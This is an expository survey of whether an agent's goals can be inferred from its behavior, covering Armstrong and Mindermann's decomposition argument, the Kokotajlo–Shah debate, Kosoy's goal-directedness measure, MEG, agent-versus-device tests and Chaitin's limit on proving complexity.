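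| A reasonable pair is well above the minimum | Conjectured |

### Would the same argument defeat physics?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the argument proves too much, because it would also show that Occam's razor fails in physics, where most people believe it works. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by combining laws L with initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. Two degenerate explanations also produce E. One starts with an empty void and has a single law that E happens. The other has E itself as the initial conditions and laws that do nothing. Both are almost as simple as the simplest explanation, for the same reason as before.

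He also pointed out that every proof in the paper is consistent with the intended pair being the simplest way to generate the policy, which he called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. Suppose the shortest program for the student's behavior consists of a goal (finish on time) and a planner that underestimates how long things take. The indifferent planner would have to contain that whole program plus a few more instructions, so it would be slightly longer. The complexity of human biases then wouldn't matter, because any program that generates human behavior has to account for them.

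Kokotajlo is right that the proofs show only that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum, not that the intended pair is far from it. The argument therefore depends on the conjecture, and the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has proposed an opposing one. Kokotajlo suspected that his own hypothesis was false and claimed only that the paper had not refuted it.

Kokotajlo's comparison with physics is less convincing. Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict what happens, which corresponds to finding the policy. Someone with unlimited computing power and data could predict everything correctly and still not know how to divide the policy into a planner and a goal. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also want to know what *would* have happened under different conditions. If the only law is that E happens, where E is everything that actually happens, then posting nuclear launch codes on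 the internet would have changed nothing.

No experiment on an agent's behavior can favor one decomposition of its policy over another. The policy already specifies what the agent would do in every situation, and every decomposition of it produces the same behavior. Physicists, by contrast, can often test competing claims by setting up new conditions.

Rohin Shah, lead author of the study that described the graduate student, raised a different objection to the hypothesis. He argued that Occam's razor may be enough to predict human behavior, but that he would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove what they did. If he is right, the shortest program for a person's behavior might describe neurons, habits and memories, and no part of it would be the goal. Kokotajlo largely agreed. He expected the simplest generator to have many components, and expected people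 to argue about which ones an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on. I think this is the most serious problem for the hypothesis, and it doesn't depend on how complex biases are.

Shah also argued that if N decompositions are about as complex as the correct one, the chance that the correct one is the simplest is about 1 in N. This argument is weaker, because it assumes that each decomposition is equally likely to be the simplest. Kokotajlo answered that many of the alternatives would be good explanations with a needless complication added, which always makes them longer.

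Armstrong's main defense of the conjecture concerned information about biases. Given a pair (p, R) and the environment, a program can compute the bias function b, which states how far the agent falls short of its goal in each situation. For the indifferent and greedy pairs, b is zero everywhere, and for the anti-greedy pair it is the same at every step. For a reasonable account of a human being, it would be enormously detailed. The reasonable pair has to contain enough information for both π and b, so if the environment is given,

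K(p, R) ≥ K(π) + K(b | shortest program for π) − O(1).

The inequality is correct, but it helps Armstrong's argument only if the last K is large. If the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, the shortest program for π already contains the planner and the goal, so computing b from it takes only a few more instructions. Armstrong accepted that there might be a simple way to get from the policy to the biases, but took nobody having found one as evidence against it. That evidence is weak, because no program can find shortest programs in general and nobody has had a person's complete policy to work with.

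The two also disagreed about measures that include running time. Kokotajlo thought such a measure might suit the mechanisms of a finite mind better than K. Armstrong pointed out that the degenerate pairs are nearly minimal for these measures too. Kokotajlo again replied that the intended pair could still be the shortest.

They also argued about the sign flip. Kokotajlo said that if Occam's razor can't distinguish (p, R) from (−p, −R), it can't distinguish any theory from a version with two canceling negations. This is true but harmless in physics, where the two versions make the same predictions and only the predictions matter. But an assistant that acts on someone's goal needs to know whether that goal is R or −R.

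### Assumptions that observation can't supply

People constantly judge what others want and how rationally they pursue it, and these judgments often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior.

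One approach is to make assumptions about what happens inside the agent. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and trust the odds, or she may have the opposite goal of losing to flatter Bob, and believe from his manner that he has the tens. If we could read Alice's algorithm, we might find that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, or that she estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls when it is below one half. This would reveal her goal only if we also assume that the variable labeled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning.

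Knowing an agent's algorithm isn't always enough to determine its goals. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses another button. The switch could have forced the agent to act against its wishes, freed it from a constraint, or changed what it enjoys. The agent's complete algorithm is only a few lines long, and it fits all three readings.

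In the comments on that post, one participant argued that ordinary assumptions would be enough to reject the goals in which everything is reversed. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seemed to him sufficient evidence. Armstrong agreed that a single bit of information can exclude any particular bad candidate, but said that many others would remain, and that adding examples until only the right goal was left would amount to writing the goal by hand. Shah asked how anyone would state precisely that people are good at achieving their goals. If human actions were making the future worse in ways nobody yet understands, an AI with that assumption might infer that people want the worse future.

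I think the number of assumptions matters less than whether they are true. The short assumption that the agent always acts optimally rules out both the indifferent planner and the sign flip, but it is false of people.

What people say about themselves doesn't remove the need for assumptions either. Someone might say, "If I were more rational, I would be exercising now." But saying this is also an action, so the complete policy already includes it. To use it as evidence about the speaker's goal, we have to assume that they are sincere and know what they want.

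### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer could learn a person's biases instead of assuming them. In place of a person, they used simulated agents that moved through random 14 by 14 grids, each with seven squares that gave a reward or penalty. One agent was optimal and five were biased. Of the biased agents, one was shortsighted, one overestimated the chance that its moves would work as intended, and one underestimated it. The other two cared too much about the near future, and only one of them foresaw its own temptations. Each of the six agents also had a version that chose randomly among actions, with better ones more likely.

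The observer modeled the planner as a neural network with a built-in structure for planning. It assumed that an agent plans in the same way on all similar grids, and it needed a further assumption, which took one of two forms:

- **Some goals are known.** The network learned the planner from 7,000 grids with known rewards, and then the observer inferred the rewards on another 1,000.
- **The agent is nearly optimal.** The network first learned to imitate an optimal agent, and then the observer adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the real agent's behavior.

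Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much true reward someone would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards. The table shows the averages over all 12 agents, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Reward collected |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner from known goals | 89.5 |
| Start from an optimal planner, then adjust planner and goals together | 86.4 |
| Assume randomly varying but sensible choices | 79.7 |
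| Assume an optimal agent | 67.0 |
| Learn planner and goals together from scratch | 2.6 |

In the last row, where the agent was optimal, learning from scratch predicted 72.4 percent of the agent's actions on new grids with the same rewards but different walls, compared with 63.6 percent for the method that started from an optimal planner. Yet the rewards inferred by learning from scratch were almost worthless. The theorems would lead us to expect this, because a flexible planner can account for the behavior with nearly any goal. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that the inferred goal is right.

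Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed, because the neural network was a poor substitute for exact planning. For the optimal agent, inference with an exact planner recovered 98.1 percent of the reward, while the learned planners recovered 86 to 89 percent. But the exact planner did very badly when its assumptions were wrong. It recovered less than 9 percent for two of the randomizing agents, and its average over all 12 was 71.9 percent, well below the learned planners' averages.

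### Known goals in place of a known planner

Later work has confirmed that wrong assumptions about the planner can make the inferred reward inaccurate. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive exact conditions for how far an agent may depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They think no realistic model of human behavior will be free of errors, so they consider it essential to know which errors are tolerable. According to work cited in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), even tiny errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward when the agent has a continuous range of actions.

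Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer rewards directly from behavior, using examples for which the reward is known, so they don't need to model the planner. On the grids that Shah and colleagues designed, 5,000 examples were enough for nearly perfect results with every type of agent. In a task with a simulated robot arm, the robot had to pick up an object and put it in a certain place, but the demonstrations only showed an arm reaching toward that place without picking anything up. A robot trained with the inferred rewards covered 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent with the true rewards, while methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

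In another set of demonstrations, the arm missed its goal in a consistent way, in the extreme case going to the goal's mirror image. The method still inferred nearly the right goals, because the known examples showed the direction of the error. An observer who saw only the behavior could not have known there was an error.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, their method gets closer to the best inference the behavior permits as the data grow. The new behavior must come from the same kind of agent as the examples, and someone must already know the true rewards for the examples. The programmer of a simulation knows these rewards, but knowing them for people requires a normative assumption, such as that a participant paid to reach a target wants to reach it.

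Other recent methods assume a specific kind of imperfection. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that people demonstrating a task pay more attention to some features than others. When a robot directs their attention to a neglected feature, the method assumes that their attention can change but their goal stays the same. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers people with false beliefs about their environment. It shows that an observer can still recover these people's reward function from their choices between short pieces of trajectories, if the choices follow a known random pattern.

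An agent may also be irrational because it is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of films before finding out that they like thrillers. The paper first assumes only that the learner's average loss from not choosing the best action shrinks toward zero. An observer can then learn which action is best by guessing that it is whatever the learner did last, and will lose little more than the learner does through its own mistakes. But no method can guarantee accurate estimates of how good the other actions are, because a learner might happen to find the best action immediately and reveal nothing about the rest.

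If the learner instead randomizes in a known way, choosing better actions more often, and its reward estimates become accurate over time, the observer can recover the values of all the actions, up to an added constant, by counting how often the learner takes each one. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' setting, the observer can therefore infer more from an agent that keeps making mistakes of a known kind than from one that stops making them.

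## Does a short description in terms of a goal show that a system has one?

An indifferent planner can reproduce any behavior without a goal, so an observer has to ask whether a system has a goal before asking which one it has. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that attributing goals and beliefs to a system is justified to the extent that it helps us predict the system's behavior.

### The intentional stance

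In what Dennett calls the physical stance, we predict what a system will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as an agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will act rationally on them.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goal-based and mechanical descriptions of a stone, a thermostat and the Go program AlphaGo. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are easier to use. A mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network would be mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature".

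These examples suggest a test in which a system counts as goal-directed if its goal has a much shorter description than its policy. The main obstacle to making this test precise is the bound on description length. A short goal, a simple environment and a short planner always yield a policy with a short description, so the required difference in length may never appear.

### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy began with a simpler definition, under which a policy is goal-directed if it is optimal for some utility function and some prior, where the prior gives a probability to each environment the agent might be in. Every policy meets this definition, because the utility function could reward only what the policy does, or the prior could give a high probability to environments where doing anything else leads to disaster.

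She then required the policy to be much more complex than the utility function U and the prior ζ together. If complexity is measured by plain description length, this seemed to rule out every policy, because "the optimal policy for U and ζ" is a short description.

Her solution was to count computation as well as program length. She treats a policy as a program that builds a circuit, which then chooses the actions. Her measure C is a weighted sum of the program's length, the time and memory it needs to build the circuit, and the time and memory the circuit needs to run. The times enter the sum as logarithms, as in Levin's measure Kt. Determining who has won a game of checkers takes little computation, but playing perfectly takes much more, so the policy can have a higher C than the goal.

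A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

Here ζ₀ is a standard prior that favors simple environments, and the relative entropy D(ζ₀‖ζ) is the penalty for departing from it. Because the condition covers every policy that does as well as π, needless complexity does not count in a policy's favor. The goal "do what π does" doesn't help either, since it is about as complex as π.

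Kosoy later realized that she didn't have to penalize computation. She replaced C with Kolmogorov complexity and ζ₀ with the Solomonoff prior. That prior is uncomputable, so there may be no program that finds the optimal policy. In that case, the bound on description length doesn't apply, just as it didn't for the game of guessing the digits of Ω. A policy has infinite goal-directed intelligence if no computable policy can do as well. One example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes its expected reward under the Solomonoff prior.

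The definition has a loophole, because D(ζ₀‖ζ) doesn't measure how complicated ζ is. It is infinite if ζ rules out anything that ζ₀ allows, which prevents dogmatic priors. But a prior that gives one contrived environment a probability of 1,023/1,024, and gives the remaining 1/1,024 to ζ₀, has a divergence of at most 10 bits, however intricate that environment is. If the environment gives a low reward for any departure from a large, patternless table of moves, the table can earn a high score.

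A version from Kosoy's *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* closes this loophole. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, state it as

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min over π′ of K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where M is the universal computer that defines the agent's prior, and π′ ranges over the policies that do at least as well as π. Hiding a table in the prior no longer pays, because the description of M would have to contain it.

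Another problem is that π's score can't exceed K(π), since π always does as well as itself, so a policy with a short program gets a low score however well it pursues its goal. A reader of Kosoy's post pointed out that explicit optimizers can have very short programs. For example, a program that searches through all plans up to some enormous limit may pursue its goal extremely well, and the program can still be short because an enormous number can have a short description. Kosoy agreed, and said she regards the version without computing costs as a toy model.

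### Do intelligent agents have well-defined goals?

Suppose a policy has very high goal-directed intelligence with respect to two different pairs of a goal and a prior. Kosoy conjectured that an agent acting optimally for the second pair would then do almost as well by the standards of the first as an agent designed for the first. Kosoy presented this in opposition to Armstrong's view that we can't deduce preferences from behavior alone.

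A commenter objected that two different utility functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy replied that the aim is to produce behavior that serves the utility function, not necessarily to identify it. For example, an observer might watch an agent with little computing power and work out what the same agent would do with more. She added that her formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, though another version might work.

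Later in her 2023 post, she conjectured that the utility function is unique in a certain sense. When a reader questioned this, she found a counterexample. If the agent never chooses a particular action, changing the utility function so that everything that could happen after that action is worth zero leaves the agent's policy optimal. She called the conjecture "obviously false" as stated and suggested ways to fix it.

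### The telos margin

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, a post on LessWrong, starts from the saying that humans are not utility maximizers but "adaptation executors", which follow a collection of evolved habits. Since some utility function fits any behavior, the post looks for the difference in how efficiently each description works. It defines an agent's telos as

telos = K(policy) + C − [K(utility function) + cost of ties],

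using the utility function that makes the bracket smallest. The constant C is the cost of turning a policy into the goal "do what the policy does", so telos is never negative.

A description of a policy in terms of a goal must include the bits needed to single out that policy among all those that are optimal for the utility function. Otherwise, a utility function that is always zero would explain any policy in almost no bits, because every policy is optimal for it. Once these bits are counted, the zero function explains nothing, since singling out the policy takes nearly as many bits as the policy's whole complexity. On the 10 by 10 grid, the goal "reach cell x" takes 6.6 bits and singling out the policy takes another 81, which together make up the 88 bits of the policy, so the margin is zero apart from constants.

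The post claims that there is no limit to how much simpler a goal can be than the behavior it explains. For any agent whose optimal policy a program can find, this is wrong. Let π₀ be the simplest policy that is optimal for U. The post weights policies by their algorithmic probability, so singling out π costs at least K(π) − K(π₀) bits. When we substitute this into the definition, K(π) cancels:

telos ≤ K(π₀) − K(U) + C.

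The margin can be large only if every optimal policy is much more complex than the goal. The bound on description length rules this out when the environment is simple and the planner is computable.

The post's main example of high telos is an AI that makes as many paperclips as possible. The post's argument that this AI's behavior is tremendously complex is that the AI can respond to whatever challenges come up. But a short planning program can respond to a great many challenges, so an AI built from such a program would have a margin close to zero. The post's example of low telos, a pocket calculator, would also have a margin close to zero, because its goal of giving the right answer is as complex as its behavior.

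The examples make more sense if we count the computation involved. A program can recognize a paperclip quickly, but finding the best way to make paperclips may take an enormous search. For a calculator, working out a sum takes about as much computation as checking it. In the post's setup, a gap between finding and checking could appear even without counting time, because the agents predict their environment by Solomonoff induction, which no program can carry out exactly.

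A commenter objected that some behavior fits no utility function. If an agent always moves from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, it seems to prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. No scores assigned to the three states can reproduce those preferences. The author answered that the utility function can score the entire history of actions and observations. This works only because such a function can reward each move for its own sake.

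### Short policies in large environments

Kosoy's measure and the telos margin identify policies that are complex compared with their goals. Michele Campolo proposed that goal-directed policies are simple compared with their environments. A typical lookup table needs a separate entry for each observation, so it gets longer as the environment grows. An agent trained to leave a maze can have a reward function that only checks for the exit. A single short procedure then produces a suitable policy from the description of a maze of any size.

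Rohin Shah agreed that this is one aspect of being goal-directed but said it isn't sufficient. A policy that always chooses action A is extremely simple, and he wouldn't call it goal-directed. Campolo replied that such an agent does nothing to make sure it can keep choosing A if something goes wrong. A commenter suggested excluding this policy because its goal concerns only the agent's own output. Campolo agreed that the distinction is useful here but didn't think goals always have to be about the world. Campolo's reply and the commenter's suggestion each add a condition unrelated to description length.

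Another commenter asked how to apply the proposal to a chess program like AlphaZero. Suppose a 100-byte program recognizes checkmate, a 50,000-byte program trains a network, and the finished network takes up a billion bytes. The policy's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes, since a program could repeat the whole training before its first move. The commenter had in mind the network, which is the algorithm that runs while the agent plays. A measure of goal-directedness could give very different results depending on whether it uses the policy's Kolmogorov complexity or the size of the network.

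### Agents and devices

None of these definitions is easy to compute, but researchers have run simpler tests. Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a "device", which responds mechanically to its inputs. They start at one half and update the probability as they watch the system move around a grid with walls and four colored balloons.

A device's next move depends on its last move and on what is in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons). These can combine in 24 ways, so there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, possible deterministic devices. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons and occasionally makes mistakes. The table shows the negative logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis assigns to what the system did, so lower numbers are better.

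| What the system does | Device | Agent | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns when it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

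These scores are natural logarithms, so going straight to a balloon is more than 900 times as likely for an agent as for a device. For the system that changes its mind, Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. If they hadn't, the agent hypothesis would have scored 92.1, worse than the device hypothesis. For the random moves, a model that gives each direction a probability of one quarter scores 138.6, better than either hypothesis. The calculation still gave a 92 percent probability that the system was a device, because agent and device were the only options.

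The results also depend on which goals are on the list. The system that turns at walls would be more likely to count as an agent if "stay close to a wall" were a possible goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the probability as subjective, since it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

Orseau and colleagues also discuss what would happen if the lists included all computable devices and goals. Under the Solomonoff prior, describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, because a device can be a planner with a goal built in. Adding a penalty for running time gives devices less weight, but if agents' planning time isn't penalized too, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of each goal twice, which shows how much the result depends on the relative weight of length and running time.

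### How well a goal predicts behavior

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, as how much better we can predict an agent's actions if we assume that it is pursuing a given goal.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. MacDermott and colleagues calculate its MEG as follows:

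1. They consider a range of mice that choose each direction with a probability proportional to e^(β·U), where U is the value of the result. A mouse with β = 0 chooses at random, and a mouse with a large β almost always goes toward the cheese.
2. They find the β that best predicts what the mouse does. Here it is ln 2, which makes the probability of going toward the cheese exactly 80 percent.
3. They subtract the average logarithm of the probability that a random guess gives to the mouse's choice (−0.69) from the average for the best prediction (−0.50). The difference, 0.19, is the MEG.

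A mouse that always goes toward the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese has the same score, because β can be negative. MEG therefore doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite, although MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark agents that do worse than chance. Multiplying the utility function by a nonzero number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score.

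If the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest MEG. They restrict what these functions can refer to instead of penalizing complex ones, though they mention a penalty as an option. If the functions could refer to the agent's own actions, the goal "do what the policy does" would give every deterministic policy the maximum score. They therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes wouldn't be very informative.

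One experiment tested MEG on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it toward the edge. As the agent's actions became more random, its MEG fell toward zero. A second test kept the agent optimal but made its task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. MEG for the true goal fell, because more policies do well on an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. But MEG stayed high for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behavior. That function was narrower than the one the agent was actually optimizing, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those were its goal.

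MEG also depends on which situations the agent encounters. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two policies differing only in their first move could end up in different parts of the environment and get very different scores.

### Comparing policies with random ones

Xu and Rivera ask whether a policy looks more like the solution to a randomly chosen goal or like a random policy. They generate policies in three ways:

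- **Random policy:** Choose an action at random for each state.
- **Dense rewards:** Give every transition a random reward, then find a nearly optimal policy.
- **Sparse rewards:** Give random rewards to only some transitions, with almost nothing for the rest, then find a nearly optimal policy.

Xu and Rivera define a policy's goal-directedness as the ratio of its probabilities under two methods of generating policies, such as sparse rewards and random choice. These probabilities are hard to calculate, so they train a classifier to predict which method generated a policy. If both methods are equally common in the training data and the classifier assigns probability p to sparse rewards, the ratio is p/(1 − p). For example, a probability of 90 percent gives a ratio of 9.

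Sparsity serves here as a proxy for simplicity, since a few rewards take less space to list than many. But a reward function can have a short description without being sparse, such as "one point on every white square."

The first experiment used 10,000 environments with 10 states and 4 actions, in which the agent could always stay where it was. The classifier's most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in one state forever. Next were how many other states it could reach directly from the states it visited, and then how long it took to start repeating itself. Optimal policies stayed in one state less often than random ones and could reach more states directly, which fits the theorem of Turner and colleagues. However, the classifier couldn't reliably distinguish policies for sparse rewards from those for dense ones. In environments with random transition probabilities, the optimal policies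 for 10,000 random reward functions were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so comparing them with random policies shows very little.

A second experiment used Taxi, a simple game in which the agent picks up and delivers passengers. When Xu and Rivera changed trained policies so that the agent was stationary less often, the classifier rated the changed policies as more goal-directed than the originals. This surprised them, and they call these results inconclusive. The classifier had probably learned to associate movement with goal-directedness.

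They also trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on math problems, giving some copies feedback on every token of an answer and others on only one or ten random tokens. A classifier using the models' internal activations correctly ordered models trained on a second collection of problems by how many tokens had received feedback. This shows that the kind of feedback a model received can be detected from its activations. The measure is also based on the assumption that models trained with sparse feedback have goals, which this result doesn't show.

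### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and several models may fit equally well.

Rajcic and Søgaard's main argument is about how finely we describe goals. A mouse that runs toward a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that stops its hunger. An experimenter could test some of these possibilities by replacing the cheese with another kind, but there would always be finer distinctions left. Interactions between agents add another difficulty. Suppose two mice are racing to find cheese and one turns away from the smell. The other has to work out whether this is a bluff or a mistake, so a model of either mouse has to include that mouse's model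 of its rival. They argue that the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

They also imagine a maze with no cheese, in which a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any cheese-seeking mouse could. MEG gives every mouse in this maze a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is also the highest possible score there, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. This is right, but MacDermott and colleagues say much the same. They describe MEG as a measure of evidence, and a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't mean there is no goal.

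Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem either, because different internal mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. The experiment is weak support for this, because the weights determine everything a network does. Anyone with examples from both tasks could usually identify a network's task by running it and seeing which examples it gets right.

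Mathematical results give the skeptics better support. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is uniquely optimal for some combination of a goal and an environment. There are usually many such combinations, so McGregor and colleagues question whether checking that a system's behavior is optimal for something can distinguish agents from non-agents.

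Even random behavior can be uniquely optimal for an agent with limited abilities. For example, suppose a driver has to take the second exit from a highway but can't remember whether they have already passed one. Always exiting and never exiting both fail. If the driver takes each exit with probability p, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. McGregor and colleagues use a puzzle like this to show that a random policy can be the only optimal one among policies without memory.

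*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a companion paper, accepts that the intentional stance is optional. Some researchers count thermostats as agents, while others insist that they only behave as if they were agents. The paper recommends studying this "as-if" agency whichever side is right.

Another reply is that a measure can be relative and still be useful. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human control of AI, argues that formal measures make the interpretation explicit, because researchers using them have to state which candidate goals they are considering. Two observers will calculate the same score if they agree on the candidates and the method, but they may disagree about the candidates, as with the system that turns at walls. Rajcic and Søgaard still accept the measures as heuristics if researchers state the assumptions and use the measures only where they fit. They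 also recommend watching agents interact in realistic simulations.

### Newer tests

An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it isn't trying. To distinguish these causes, Everitt and colleagues (2025) first estimated what a language model can do and then checked how fully it uses those abilities. Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach could handle some of their own counterexamples.

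*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes FIT-Eval, a test that Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. One part grades how stable a system's goal is. A system gets a 0 if it only reacts, a 1 if it can restate its goal but is easy to redirect, and a 2 if it keeps its goal within a single context or for a short time. The test doesn't measure the length of any description.

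In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) study both the behavior and the internals of OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B. They asked it to navigate to a goal square on grids of different sizes, with and without obstacles. It chose optimal moves less often when grids were larger or had more obstacles, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

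They then added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of trials, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. An observer who saw only these moves might conclude that the model wanted keys for their own sake, or that it had misjudged what the key was for.

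To see what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations. The probes recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, and some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that looked like mistakes on the real grid could be sensible given the map. After the model reasoned about its move, the probes recovered the map less clearly and the next action more easily.

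This evidence helps distinguish a mistaken belief from a lack of interest in the goal, which is often impossible from behavior alone. However, Arghal and colleagues had given the model its goal, so they knew what to look for. To find an unknown goal, they would first need a list of candidates, like Orseau and colleagues' four balloons.

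## Can observation settle whether a goal is simple or complex?

An observer can prove that a simple goal is enough to produce an agent's behavior by writing down one that does. It is much harder to prove that only a complex goal is enough, because failing to find a simple goal doesn't show that there isn't one.

A short goal that fits an agent's behavior may not be the agent's actual goal, so observing the behavior could at most reveal how complex the simplest fitting goal is.

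### Why nobody can prove that a goal must be complex

In the early 1970s, Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system has a limit beyond which it can't prove any particular object to be complex. Take a system with fixed axioms and rules, in which a program can check proofs and every provable statement is true. Choose a number L and consider a program that works as follows:

1. Go through all possible proofs in order of length.
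2. Stop at the first valid proof of a statement of the form "K(x) is greater than L".
3. Print the string x that appears in that statement.

The program consists of the proof checker, a few instructions and the digits of L. Suppose the checker and the instructions take 50,000 bits and L is 60,000. The program is then well under 60,000 bits. If it stopped, it would print a string that no program of 60,000 bits or less can print, which is a contradiction. So the program never stops, and the system contains no proof that any particular string has a complexity above 60,000. Yet the counting argument shows that nearly all strings of a million bits have a complexity far above 60,000.

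Stronger axioms don't help much. A system with more axioms needs a longer proof checker, and the limit can rise only by about as many bits as the checker gains.

The same argument works for goals. Suppose the program searches for a proof that every goal fitting some policy π has complexity above L, and then prints π. The goal "do what π does" fits π and is only slightly longer than the program that prints π, so for large enough L there can't be such a proof. This holds even if the observer has π's complete table of moves.

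Observers can still prove weaker statements. On the 10 by 10 grid, they can check all 100 goals of the form "reach cell x" and prove that none fits. With enough time, they can also run every program below a certain length for a million steps and prove that none prints the table within that limit. Neither result rules out a short goal of another kind or a short program that takes longer.

How the behavior came about can also be strong evidence. If someone fills in a table of moves by tossing coins, the chance that the table has a description more than 20 bits shorter than itself is less than one in a million. But the observer has to know that the moves came from coin tosses, which the table alone doesn't show.

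### Orderly behavior that passes for random

Proof is out of reach, and statistical tests can mislead an observer, because a goal may have a pattern even when the agent's moves appear to have none. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the example of the sequence 1234567891011…, which has no apparent statistical regularity although a very short program prints it. The paper also points out that adding an action to a sequence can lower its complexity. For example, a million steps to the right are easier to describe than 873,911 of them.

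People soon recognize the sequence of counting numbers, but the pattern in a pseudorandom generator's output can be much harder to find. Suppose an agent moves on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid. A generator takes a 256-bit seed and a cell's number, and returns two bits that stand for one of the four directions. The agent earns a point whenever it moves in the direction given for its cell. A complete table of its moves takes two million bits, but a description of its goal needs only the seed and the generator's program, which might take a few thousand bits.

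Suppose an observer sees all million entries of the table but doesn't know the seed. The four moves are about equally common, neighboring cells seem unrelated, and a file compressor can't shrink the table. Trying every seed would mean checking about 10^77 possibilities.

If the generator is secure, no fast test, however clever, can tell this agent's table from a table of coin tosses. Such a test would also tell the generator's output from random bits, which is impossible by the definition of a secure generator. Johan Håstad and colleagues proved in 1999 that secure generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. These are functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but that no fast program can reverse, except on a negligible fraction of inputs. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The observer therefore has to assume that a particular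 generator is secure.

A test that does find a pattern is more informative. If a compressor shrinks the table to 10,000 bits, the compressed file and the program that unpacks it together form a short description of the agent's policy. "Do what this policy does" is then a short goal that fits the agent's behavior.

### Counting bits on the grid

In practice, observers compare a few explanations and prefer the one that describes the recorded behavior in the fewest bits. On the 10 by 10 grid, one explanation is a table of moves, which takes 2 bits for each cell in which the observer has seen the agent move. Another is the goal "reach cell x", which takes 6.6 bits to name the target, plus one bit for each of those cells where two moves are equally good, to record which one the agent chose.

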